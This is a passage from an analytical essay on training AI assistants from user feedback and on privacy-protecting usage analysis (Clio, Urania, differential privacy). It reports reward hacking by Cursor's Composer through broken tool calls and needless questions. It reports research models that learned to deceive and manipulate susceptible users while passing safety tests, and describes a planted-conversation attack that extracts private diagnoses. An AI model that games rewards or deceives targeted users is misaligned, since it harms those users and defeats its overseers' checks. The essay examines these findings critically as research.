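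In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and the model responded 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it isn't clear how precise these figures are. The first two measures also resemble the rewards used in training, so they would be expected to improve. Checking whether the code had fewer bugs a month later would be a more independent test.

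### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer often uses tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor threw out training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Those examples couldn't count against the model, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1, and an example with a broken call is discarded, so it counts as 0. On a task with a 20 percent chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, which is less than a broken call earns. Training therefore discourages real attempts at hard tasks but not broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

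In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the rate of edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

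At Meta, training on hearts had the opposite effect, roughly halving follow-up questions. Neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking. Someone who wants a cover letter shortened benefits from one question about which jobs matter but is annoyed by five questions, so a company can't fix the problem by rewarding or penalising questions in general.

### Whether users are harder to fool than benchmarks

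Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live use gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that the hacking is also harder to hide. A model that cheats on a benchmark just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will notice if it doesn't work, so each attempt at reward hacking in effect serves as a bug report.

Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition they state themselves. In both of their examples it didn't. The broken calls and the needless questions may well have annoyed users, but the reward didn't reflect that. Cursor's staff found the second problem by watching the rate of edits, but the article doesn't say how they found the first.

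The GPT-4o update gives the claim some support. Hundreds of millions of people found within days what the launch tests had missed. Yet users in the A/B test had liked the same model, and the complaints after the launch came from the most vocal users. GG, which was only slightly less flattering, then stayed the default. Users tolerated this milder case, which is a serious weakness when a company makes many small changes in the same direction.

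The claim is most convincing for faults that users can see straight away. A programmer will notice that a program won't start but may miss a security hole, and an edit containing one can stay in the code and earn a reward. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so problems that appear later aren't reflected in it. Jackson and colleagues expect better feedback as the model takes on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result. That should help with incomplete work but not with faults that stay hidden after the task is done.

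Users can miss a known security hole that a benchmark can check for every time, but a benchmark can't show that a technically correct edit wasn't what the programmer meant.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explored what might happen if some users reward harmful behaviour. The researchers trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained the assistant on the conversations with the most positive and most negative ratings, then collected new ones.

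They set up four situations in which honest or responsible answers could cost the assistant approval:

| Situation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
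| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first tests, every simulated user could be won over by harmful answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would come to value difficult advice, so the researchers made only some users susceptible. Background information in the conversations described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when it wasn't told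 outright that these users were gullible.

Harm that affects only a few users is hard to find. If a model gives harmful advice to only 2 percent of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing none of it. The average satisfaction score would look fine. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference after training on user feedback, presumably because their questions don't contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour.

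Annotators offer some protection against this problem. They usually judge conversations that other people started, so a model has no information about who will rate it. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but it can't treat each annotator differently.

The experiment is limited by its use of simulated users instead of real people. Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward bad behaviour, and they describe the feedback in the advice setting as unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if such feedback exists, but not how many users give it or whether ordinary amounts of noise would outweigh it. Running the same test on real, vulnerable people would be unethical.

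### Later tests

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* to test whether bad feedback makes a model more deceptive in general. They simulated about 20,000 therapy conversations with well-meaning and "biased" users. They trained a small Llama model on the conversations users had rated highest, then gave it a separate test of deception.

On that test, 27.9 percent of the model's answers were deceptive when no users were biased, 30.5 percent when 10 percent were, and 36.5 percent when all were. A second training method, which also used the lowest-rated conversations, gave 31.1 and 32.2 percent.

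Hu and colleagues conclude that 10 percent biased users are enough to make a model noticeably more dishonest, but the evidence is thin. The percentages suggest a test of about 180 questions, so the rise in deceptive answers from 27.9 to 30.5 percent is only four or five answers. With 20 percent biased users, the rate was lower, at 28.8 percent. On another test, honesty fell with only 5 percent biased users, from 47.8 to 44.9 percent under the first method and from 48.0 to 41.4 percent under the second. It is plausible that biased users make a model more dishonest, but the experiment can't establish how few it takes.

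*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in three tasks, one of which was writing product descriptions. Small gains in success came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation or harmful rhetoric. The paper also tested the product descriptions on real people, and the trained models were more likely to persuade them to buy. This weakens the objection that nothing can be learned about real users from simulated ones, though it doesn't prove that the deception persuaded the buyers.

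### Choosing weights and setting limits

The simplest safeguard is to give user feedback a low weight, which weakens its influence on the model but doesn't change which behaviors it rewards. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the damage. They saw no obvious reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, but that version still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original model and asked half as many follow-up questions.

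Han and colleagues suggest that future work use a stricter rule, counting hearts only when a reply is helpful enough. Invented scores between 0 and 1 for two replies to an unclear message illustrate the difference. The totals give helpfulness a weight of 0.7.

| Reply | Hearts | Helpfulness | Total if hearts have a weight of 0.1 | Total if hearts have a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bye, sending love!" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
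| "What would you like help with?" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

If the scores are simply added, the goodbye ranks first once the weight on hearts is high enough. Requiring a helpfulness score of at least 0.5 rules out the goodbye at any weight. The company still has to choose the threshold, and the rule works only if the helpfulness model gives bad replies low scores. If the model favoured flattery as users do, flattering replies would still pass.

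Williams and colleagues showed how a strict rule can fail. Before each round of training, they had another AI model remove conversations it judged harmful. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned instead to discourage people from travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

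Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to stop the manipulation in therapy chats, even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a company relying on those tests might have thought it had solved the problem.

### Tests that can stop a launch, and people who can

A behaviour test before launch has an advantage over rules built into training, because the model hasn't been trained to pass it. Relying on Meta's heart predictor alone to approve new versions would therefore be a mistake, particularly for versions trained on that same predictor. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

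However, testing reveals only the problems that the test's designers thought to look for. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, even though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Williams and colleagues' models passed sycophancy tests while manipulating a minority of users. The researchers recommend inspecting flagged conversations like those used in training, which only the company can do. Testing the same request with different personal details would also help, because an average score can hide cases where an assistant gives a confident person and a dependent person opposite advice about drugs.

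Expert testers can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, as OpenAI's did with HH. But their judgment is subjective and hard to compare between versions, and testers with a strong idea of how an assistant should sound may object to changes that users reasonably want. OpenAI's testers were right about HH, but one case can't show how often such instincts are right.

The April 2025 failure was also due to the experts' lack of authority. They could raise concerns but not stop the launch, and OpenAI chose the version with the better metrics. OpenAI's promise to block launches on the basis of qualitative evidence addresses this problem, if the company keeps it when a model is popular and competitors are gaining ground.

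Expert review also takes time, which makes it hard to combine with very frequent releases. Cursor's automated tests fit into a five-hour cycle, but if a tester needed a full day to work out why a new version felt wrong, Cursor could ship four more in that time.

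## Analysing usage without exposing individuals

Finding problems that average ratings hide requires reading the conversations. But these can contain private information, such as the name, address and work history in a cover letter, or mentions of illnesses and debts. Several AI companies have therefore built systems in which a language model reads the conversations and researchers see only summaries of large groups of them.

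### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system Anthropic uses, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps.

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details, so a request about a particular person's letter to a particular hospital should become "the user wants to shorten a cover letter". Ordinary code extracts simpler features, such as the number of messages.
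2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts the conversations into groups, or clusters.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The second condition stops one person's hundred chats from forming a group.
4. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group, compares them with some from other groups, and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
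5. Claude rates the privacy of each description from 1, which identifies a person or a very small group, to 5, which identifies nobody. Clio removes groups rated 1 or 2. A description rated 3 might still narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

Clio also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to narrower subjects. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

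### Testing Clio

Anthropic's reviewers read 200 conversations and judged that Claude had summarised 96 percent of them correctly. The most common mistake was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that, on average, about 3 percent of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there.

To test the whole process, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio placed 94 percent under the right subject, compared with 5 percent for random guessing, and its accuracy exceeded 92 percent in every language. On a second set, about harmful or unethical subjects, its accuracy was 84 percent. Real conversations are probably messier than the ones Claude wrote, so Clio may be a little less accurate on them.

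They also apply only to the subjects of conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original tests didn't cover questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt, which matter most for learning what users want. If a researcher asks what frustrated the user in each conversation, Claude will tend to find a frustration in all of them unless "nothing" is an allowed answer. Claude may also exaggerate, for example by describing ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

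To test privacy, the researchers ran an automated rater on 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10 percent of the conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The rater correctly classified about 98 percent of 1,237 test examples. But the researchers made the private examples by adding invented personal details to harmless descriptions, and real leaks may be harder to spot.

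Finding no leaks in a small number of groups is also limited evidence that leaks are rare. If the groups had averaged 100 conversations, there would have been 50 of them, and finding no leaks in 50 groups is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6 percent.

Tamkin and colleagues rely on several imperfect barriers rather than a formal privacy guarantee, which they consider difficult to give for free text. They acknowledge that a detail could get past every barrier if the barriers fail in related ways. This worry is reasonable when the same family of models writes the summaries, describes the groups and checks the result. A description could also reveal something sensitive about a small community without naming anyone in it.

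### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI took a different approach for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed personal information, and none of the researchers read any messages. Language models then read each message with part of the conversation before it and classified it using five sets of labels that the researchers had written in advance. One set recorded whether the message was for paid work, and another whether the user was asking for information or advice, trying to get something done, or expressing a view or feeling.

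Nearly 80 percent of use fell under practical guidance, writing or seeking information. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Requests for information or advice scored better than requests to do something, both in users' direct feedback and in a model's estimates of satisfaction.

The researchers used a data clean room to compare people with different jobs and education. According to United Nations University, the researchers could run only pre-approved queries there, and each result had to cover at least 100 users.

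Fixed labels are less likely to reveal private details, because the published result is a count under a heading that someone wrote beforehand. They also make months easier to compare, whereas two runs of Clio on the same conversations produce different groups. But under OpenAI's scheme the cover-letter request would count only as a writing task for work, while Clio could in principle find a group of people whose letters had lost something important, even if nobody had thought to look for one. Anthropic now recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended groups for finding out what those categories contain.

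OpenAI excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, gave their age as under 18 or weren't logged in. Respecting an opt-out is right, but we may learn little from the study about the people who care most about privacy.

### Differential privacy

Neither system can put a number on how much its results might reveal about one person. Differential privacy does this by comparing two versions of the data, x and x′, which are identical except that one of them includes one extra record. A record might be a single conversation. An analysis M, which must involve some randomness, is differentially private if, for every possible set of results E,

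Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The same must hold with x and x′ swapped. This means that adding or removing one record can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ.

The number ε (epsilon) determines how strong the privacy guarantee is. At ε = 0, no record affects the results, so the analysis is useless. Including a record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times at ε = 1, and about 148 times at ε = 5. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain conversation is in the data. If δ is zero, seeing the results can raise that estimate to at most 73 percent at ε = 1 and 99.3 percent at ε = 5.

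These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller. The guarantee also covers only what a person's own record adds. If a study finds that most nurses use an assistant for discharge notes, people can infer that a particular nurse probably does too, whether or not that nurse took part.

### A survey with coin flips

Randomised response, a survey method, shows how the formula works. Suppose a company wants to know how many users have asked its assistant about a medical problem they have told nobody else about. Each user secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails.

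Someone whose true answer is yes will say yes three quarters of the time (half the time by telling the truth and a quarter by chance). Someone whose true answer is no will say yes a quarter of the time. Either answer is therefore at most three times as likely from one person as from another. So e^ε is 3, which makes ε equal to ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero.

The company can still estimate the total. If p is the true share, the share who say yes should be

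1/4 + p/2.

If 35 percent say yes, p is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20 percent. The company has learned something about the group but much less about each member, because only 43 percent of the people who said yes really have such a problem.

The price is precision. With n truthful answers, the variance of the estimate, which measures its random error, is 0.20 × 0.80 / n, or 0.16/n. With coin flips it is 4 × 0.35 × 0.65 / n, or 0.91/n, because doubling the observed share also doubles its error. Dividing 0.91 by 0.16 gives about 5.7, so the company needs 5.7 times as many people to get an equally precise answer. A direct survey of 1,000 would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and matching it would take about 5,700 people. (This assumes that people answer a direct question honestly.)

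If people trusted the company with their true answers, it could add the randomness once, to the total. For 1,000 people and the same ε, the randomness would typically change the total by one or two people, or less than 0.2 percentage points. The results would be far more accurate, but the company would know everyone's answer.

### Urania

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to the kind of analysis Clio does, adding noise centrally. A language model first summarises each conversation, and the system converts the summary into numbers. A differentially private algorithm chooses the centres of the groups, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small.

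Next, a language model reads summaries of some of the conversations in each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each summary from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones. Finally, a language model writes a description of each group from those keywords alone.

That last step is the main difference from Clio. The model that writes the description is never given a conversation or a summary of one, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on whether it follows instructions. The guarantee also holds no matter what anyone does with the noisy keywords afterwards.

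Anthropic hadn't released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats. They measured how many of the topics in the simplified Clio's descriptions also appeared in Urania's. In the table, the total ε is the sum of the ε values they allowed for choosing the centres, counting keywords, measuring group sizes and building the keyword list.

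| Their name for the setting | Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability by | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 2,981 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 148 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting provides only a fairly weak formal guarantee, and it loses more than nine tenths of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to about 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the private grouping algorithm and hope that better algorithms will lose less.

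An AI judge nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons, but both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored their descriptions separately. Urania's descriptions could also lose detail. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would penalise this loss of detail more than the AI judge did.

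They also tested for leaks by running both systems with and without one sensitive conversation among 100 artificial ones. A simple detector was used to predict from the descriptions whether the sensitive conversation had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With only 200 runs, chance could easily produce a gap that small. The test therefore gives some evidence that a weak attack fails against both systems, but less evidence that one is safer than the other.

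Google has since applied Urania to conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to make or edit images, often of themselves or their families (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026).

### When planted conversations reveal private details

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, studied a stronger attack, in which an outsider who knows a few facts about someone tries to learn what illness they have discussed with an assistant. The outsider plants conversations designed to be grouped with that person's chat and to make the group's description reveal the illness.

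The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 public conversations. They started with only each target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attack produced a diagnosis for 65 percent of the targets, nearly all of them correct. When it ran on Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed Clio's instructions, the attack produced a diagnosis for 17 percent, all of them correct. An AI model guessing from the known facts alone was right about 22 percent of the time, but it couldn't distinguish its correct guesses from its wrong ones.

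Larger datasets offered more protection. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attack succeeded for only 2 percent of targets, although by then the outsider knew five symptoms. The automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the researchers had extracted an illness.

Urania resisted the attack better. Its noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in the description, so at ε = 25, between 15 and 51 percent of the illnesses the attack named were correct, depending on the models. At ε = 50, between 58 and 100 percent were correct. Both ε values are much too high for a strong privacy guarantee, and the researchers chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's privacy check.

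Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic questioned some of their assumptions about what an attacker could do, but acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

In August, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The teams received only descriptions and counts, which Anthropic also published. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published descriptions and failed, but they linked one of the groups described to a popular open-source project. Because of this, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

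Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. The conversations would also have to be picked at random from a very large pool and get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial team never tested this kind of attack, and that outside researchers or people they know might learn a study's design in advance.

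Random selection strengthens Anthropic's argument. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, the target's chat will usually not be in it, and the attacker will have to plant about 1,000 times as many conversations. But an attack could still succeed in rare cases, and a company can't easily tell which users would be exposed. A formal guarantee protects those users too, provided ε is small.

### Rare needs disappear first

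Each of these protections hides uncommon requests before common ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about using the assistant with a screen reader. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of them. If the minimum group size is 50, Clio will drop the group or merge it with another small one, and the people who build the assistant may never learn about these requests. Requests for help with cover letters would easily exceed the minimum. Raising the minimum to protect privacy hides more of the uncommon requests.

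Noise has a similar effect because it doesn't shrink when a group is small. At Urania's strictest setting, the noise in each keyword count is typically about seven conversations. That hardly matters for a word that appears in 500 conversations, but it can hide a word that appears in only five. The fixed keyword list causes further losses, and probably explains what happened to the user who asked about Russian.

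When Liu and colleagues moved from the weakest private setting to the next one, the number of descriptions fell by 11 percent but the share of topics covered fell by 36 percent. They suspect the grouping algorithm systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

The rarer an answer is, the more people a coin-flip survey needs relative to a direct one. When the true share is 20 percent, it needs 5.7 times as many people for the same precision. When the share is 1 percent, it needs about 77 times as many.

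It can also be hard to learn how attributes combine. According to *SHIP* (2026), most earlier work on discovering categories with differential privacy releases each attribute separately. A company might therefore learn how many conversations were in Armenian and how many contained complaints, but not what Armenian speakers complained about.

Larger samples can reveal some needs that smaller ones miss. A million conversations would contain about 100 about screen readers, enough to pass a minimum of 50. At Clio's 2024 prices, the analysis would cost about $500. But if only 30 people in the world have a particular need, no sample is large enough, and a company that wants to know about it has to ask them directly.

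### Privacy from the company itself

Clio's minimum cluster sizes and Urania's noise limit what people can learn from the results. The company still has the original conversations in its logs, which it keeps for as long as its terms allow, and anyone who stole the logs could read them directly.

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes two versions of Clio. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its employees don't see the conversations. The other version looks for misuse, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. That version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check.

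There are good reasons to let Anthropic trace the patterns Clio finds back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so Anthropic found the network only by seeing the pattern and then investigating the accounts. But a user who reads that Clio protects privacy could easily assume that this protection applies to every use of the tool.

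Randomised response does protect people from the company, because it randomises each answer before the company receives it. It works much better for yes-or-no questions than for longer texts such as cover letters. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google has built for longer texts. The user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A separate service releases the key only to those programs, and only when they run inside secure hardware meant to stop even the server's operator from seeing the data. There, a language model can summarise each upload before another program combines the results and adds noise, so that only the noisy totals leave the hardware.

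Google publishes the code and keeps a public record of the approved programs, so outsiders can check what the system does with the data. They still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The system also doesn't yet prevent leaks through indirect clues, such as how long a program takes to run or how large an encrypted file is.

Both this system and Urania count each upload or conversation as a separate record, but people tend to return to the same problem. If someone discusses an illness in 20 conversations, the limit on that person's privacy loss can be as high as 20 times ε. At Urania's strictest setting that would be 100, which is no protection in practice. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem.

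Keeping conversations hidden from the company also makes mistakes in the analysis harder to find. In the pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups. The researchers had tested their questions on a public collection of chats, which they could read. Some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations, and nobody on the project could read those conversations to find out why.

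## When honest feedback could cost the user

Someone deciding whether to rate an answer about an illness or a debt probably knows nothing about Clio's minimum group sizes or the noise Urania adds. They decide based on what they think could happen to them. If that worries them, they may give no feedback or say something safer than what they really think.

Users might fear that an employer, a teacher or friends will think less of them, or that a leak, a court case or a sale will expose the conversation. They might fear losing their account or hearing from the police. Or they might like something the assistant does, such as discussing drug doses frankly, and expect the company to stop it after finding out.

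Researchers have direct evidence only for the fear of being judged, and it comes from surveys about using AI rather than from ratings of answers. Companies' terms and past events make the other feared consequences plausible, but they don't show that these fears stop anyone from giving honest feedback.

### Students who say everyone else uses AI

Surveys of how many people use AI in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) suspected that some people were hiding their use, so they asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use and their peers' use. They included the indirect question about peers because people who are embarrassed to admit something may still reveal how common it is when they describe others.

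About 60 percent of the students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. If 90 percent is right, about a third of the students who used AI denied it, even though the survey was anonymous.

But the students may have overestimated their peers' use. The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate how much others drink, and quotes a respondent who thought a small group of heavy AI users made the habit look universal. If the true figure were 75 percent, a fifth of users would have denied their use, and the rest of the gap would come from students overestimating how many others used AI.

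The wording of the question could also explain some of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90 percent of students believed that the average student used AI. If 60 percent of students use AI, the typical student uses it, so everyone could have given that answer truthfully. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* argues that the two figures should match because the respondents and their peers belong to the same population. That is true if each student estimated the share of peers who use AI, but not if each described a typical student.

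The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Most cited shame and worries about seeming incompetent. Some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy", and one thought students feared expulsion. That fear has some basis, since Imas says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that some teachers threaten harsh consequences for using AI. These explanations make under-reporting plausible, but they are guesses about why other people might lie and can't show how many did. Comparing students' answers with their own usage records, with their permission, would be a much better test.

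### Hiding AI from colleagues

Working adults describe similar pressure. In Anthropic's pilot interviews, 69 percent of the general group mentioned a stigma around using AI at work, and 70 percent of the creative professionals mentioned trying to manage their peers' judgment. One fact-checker kept silent when a colleague said they hated AI, and told nobody at work how they did their job. A map artist didn't want their business associated with AI.

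These percentages are of the people who raised the subject, so the overall share who hide their AI use could be much lower. Those who hid it from colleagues and clients still described it to Anthropic and agreed to let it publish the transcripts. The figures therefore give more reason to worry about honesty in a survey run by an employer than in feedback given through a thumbs-down button.

That distinction is less clear when the employer supplies the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, organisations can set their own rules on access to conversations in workspaces they manage. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* that since May 2026 workspace administrators have been able to view and export any user's conversations.

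Suppose the person with the cover letter wrote it on a work account to apply for a job elsewhere. They have good reason not to draw attention to it. A thumbs-down probably adds little risk, because an administrator could read the letter anyway, but the user may not know that.

### What one click sends

The table compares the terms for the three companies' consumer assistants. It draws on the pages on model training described earlier, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the October 2026 version of Google's Gemini terms.

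| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini, with saved activity turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can use | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, with custom styles and preferences | The feedback and context such as the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps |
| How long it keeps this | No separate period for feedback | 5 years | Up to three years once reviewed |
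| Link to the user | OpenAI reduces the personal information in training data | Anthropic removes the user ID before using it | Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account |
| Training use if the user has opted out | Yes | The feedback terms make no exception for people who opted out | Yes |

Anthropic's business terms are more explicit than its consumer terms. Anthropic doesn't normally train on business customers' conversations, but it may when someone sends feedback.

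People who have done the most to protect their privacy give up the most of it when they send feedback. If someone turns off saved activity in Gemini, Google normally keeps their chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. If they then send feedback about a bad recipe, Google may also receive the questions they asked about a divorce the previous evening and keep them for up to three years. Someone who already lets Google save their chats and train on them gives up much less.

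Users who understand these terms therefore have a reason to complain less, and the company will hear least from the people who care most about privacy. Users who don't understand them may reveal more than they meant to, especially if the privacy notice appears only after they vote.

Deleting a conversation after giving feedback on it may not remove the company's copy. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Google keeps chats that reviewers have already read, even after the user deletes them. Removing an account ID also doesn't remove identifying details from the text, such as the name usually found at the top of a cover letter.

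### Courts, search results and sales

Users also can't be sure a company will be able to keep its promises. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times. The order covered chats users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most developers' data. It didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data. An individual with a medical question therefore lacked the protection that large organisations had.

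OpenAI no longer had to keep new conversations after 26 September 2025. In October it was still storing some data from April to September, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It said that only a small legal and security team could access the data, and that it had no plans at that time to hand it over. OpenAI was a party to the case and called the demand an overreach, so its account is not neutral. But nobody disputes that a court made the company keep conversations users had deleted, which is the fact that matters most to them.

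A product's own features can also expose users' conversations, as when ChatGPT conversations that people had shared appeared in search results. A company may try to sell its records. In 2026, a dispute arose over the sale of users' chats from Character.AI, which offers AI companions.

None of these events began with someone clicking a feedback button, and avoiding the button wouldn't have protected anyone. They might still have made people more guarded, but no one seems to have published a measurement of this. A company could check its own data by comparing how often people rated answers about health and money before and after the news. The same comparison for answers about recipes would show whether people had simply become less interested in rating anything.

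### Losing an account or a feature

OpenAI has said that it may refer users who threaten other people to the police. Companies also look for violations of their own rules. Anthropic keeps conversations that its automated systems have flagged for up to two years, and the scores those systems assign for up to seven years.

Such checks usually begin with the conversation itself, so a user can't avoid them by not rating responses. But feedback can bring in a human reader. Google has trained staff review feedback to "identify, address and report potential problems", and notes that the law sometimes requires this. It doesn't say there who might receive a report. A user who has asked about something illegal can't easily work out how much giving feedback adds to the risk, and loses almost nothing by not giving it.

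The companies' terms also give users some reason to fear losing a feature. Google uses feedback to help Gemini avoid unsafe requests and answers. OpenAI offers programmes such as Daybreak to people who do sensitive security work, and may use what they type there to strengthen its safeguards, even if they have opted out of training. A security researcher who reports that the assistant wrote a working attack might reasonably expect it to refuse next time.

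This fear doesn't always keep people silent. Many of the people who campaigned to bring back GPT-4o said publicly that they were attached to it, even though OpenAI saw unhealthy emotional reliance as a problem to reduce. They had already lost the model by then, so they had little reason to hide what they valued. People who still have a feature they like have more to lose by speaking up, and counting posts misses those who stay silent.

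### Wikipedia after the surveillance revelations

The best-known attempt to measure this kind of silence online is *Chilling Effects* (2016), by Jon Penney, a research fellow at Citizen Lab. *Chilling Effects* found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell by nearly 30 percent after June 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden that revealed PRISM, a US government online surveillance programme. A chilling effect is a drop in lawful activity because people fear the consequences.

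The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) describes Penney's study of 48 articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb". Penney had 415 people rate how sensitive the subjects were, for example by whether they would delete their browser history after reading about them. He then fitted one trend line to the articles' monthly views before June 2013 and another to the views after it, and measured the gap between the two lines at that point.

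The most persuasive result is that the drop was larger for more sensitive subjects. According to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, views of articles about US security forces fell much less. But an earlier study found a drop of only 5 percent in sensitive Google searches, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

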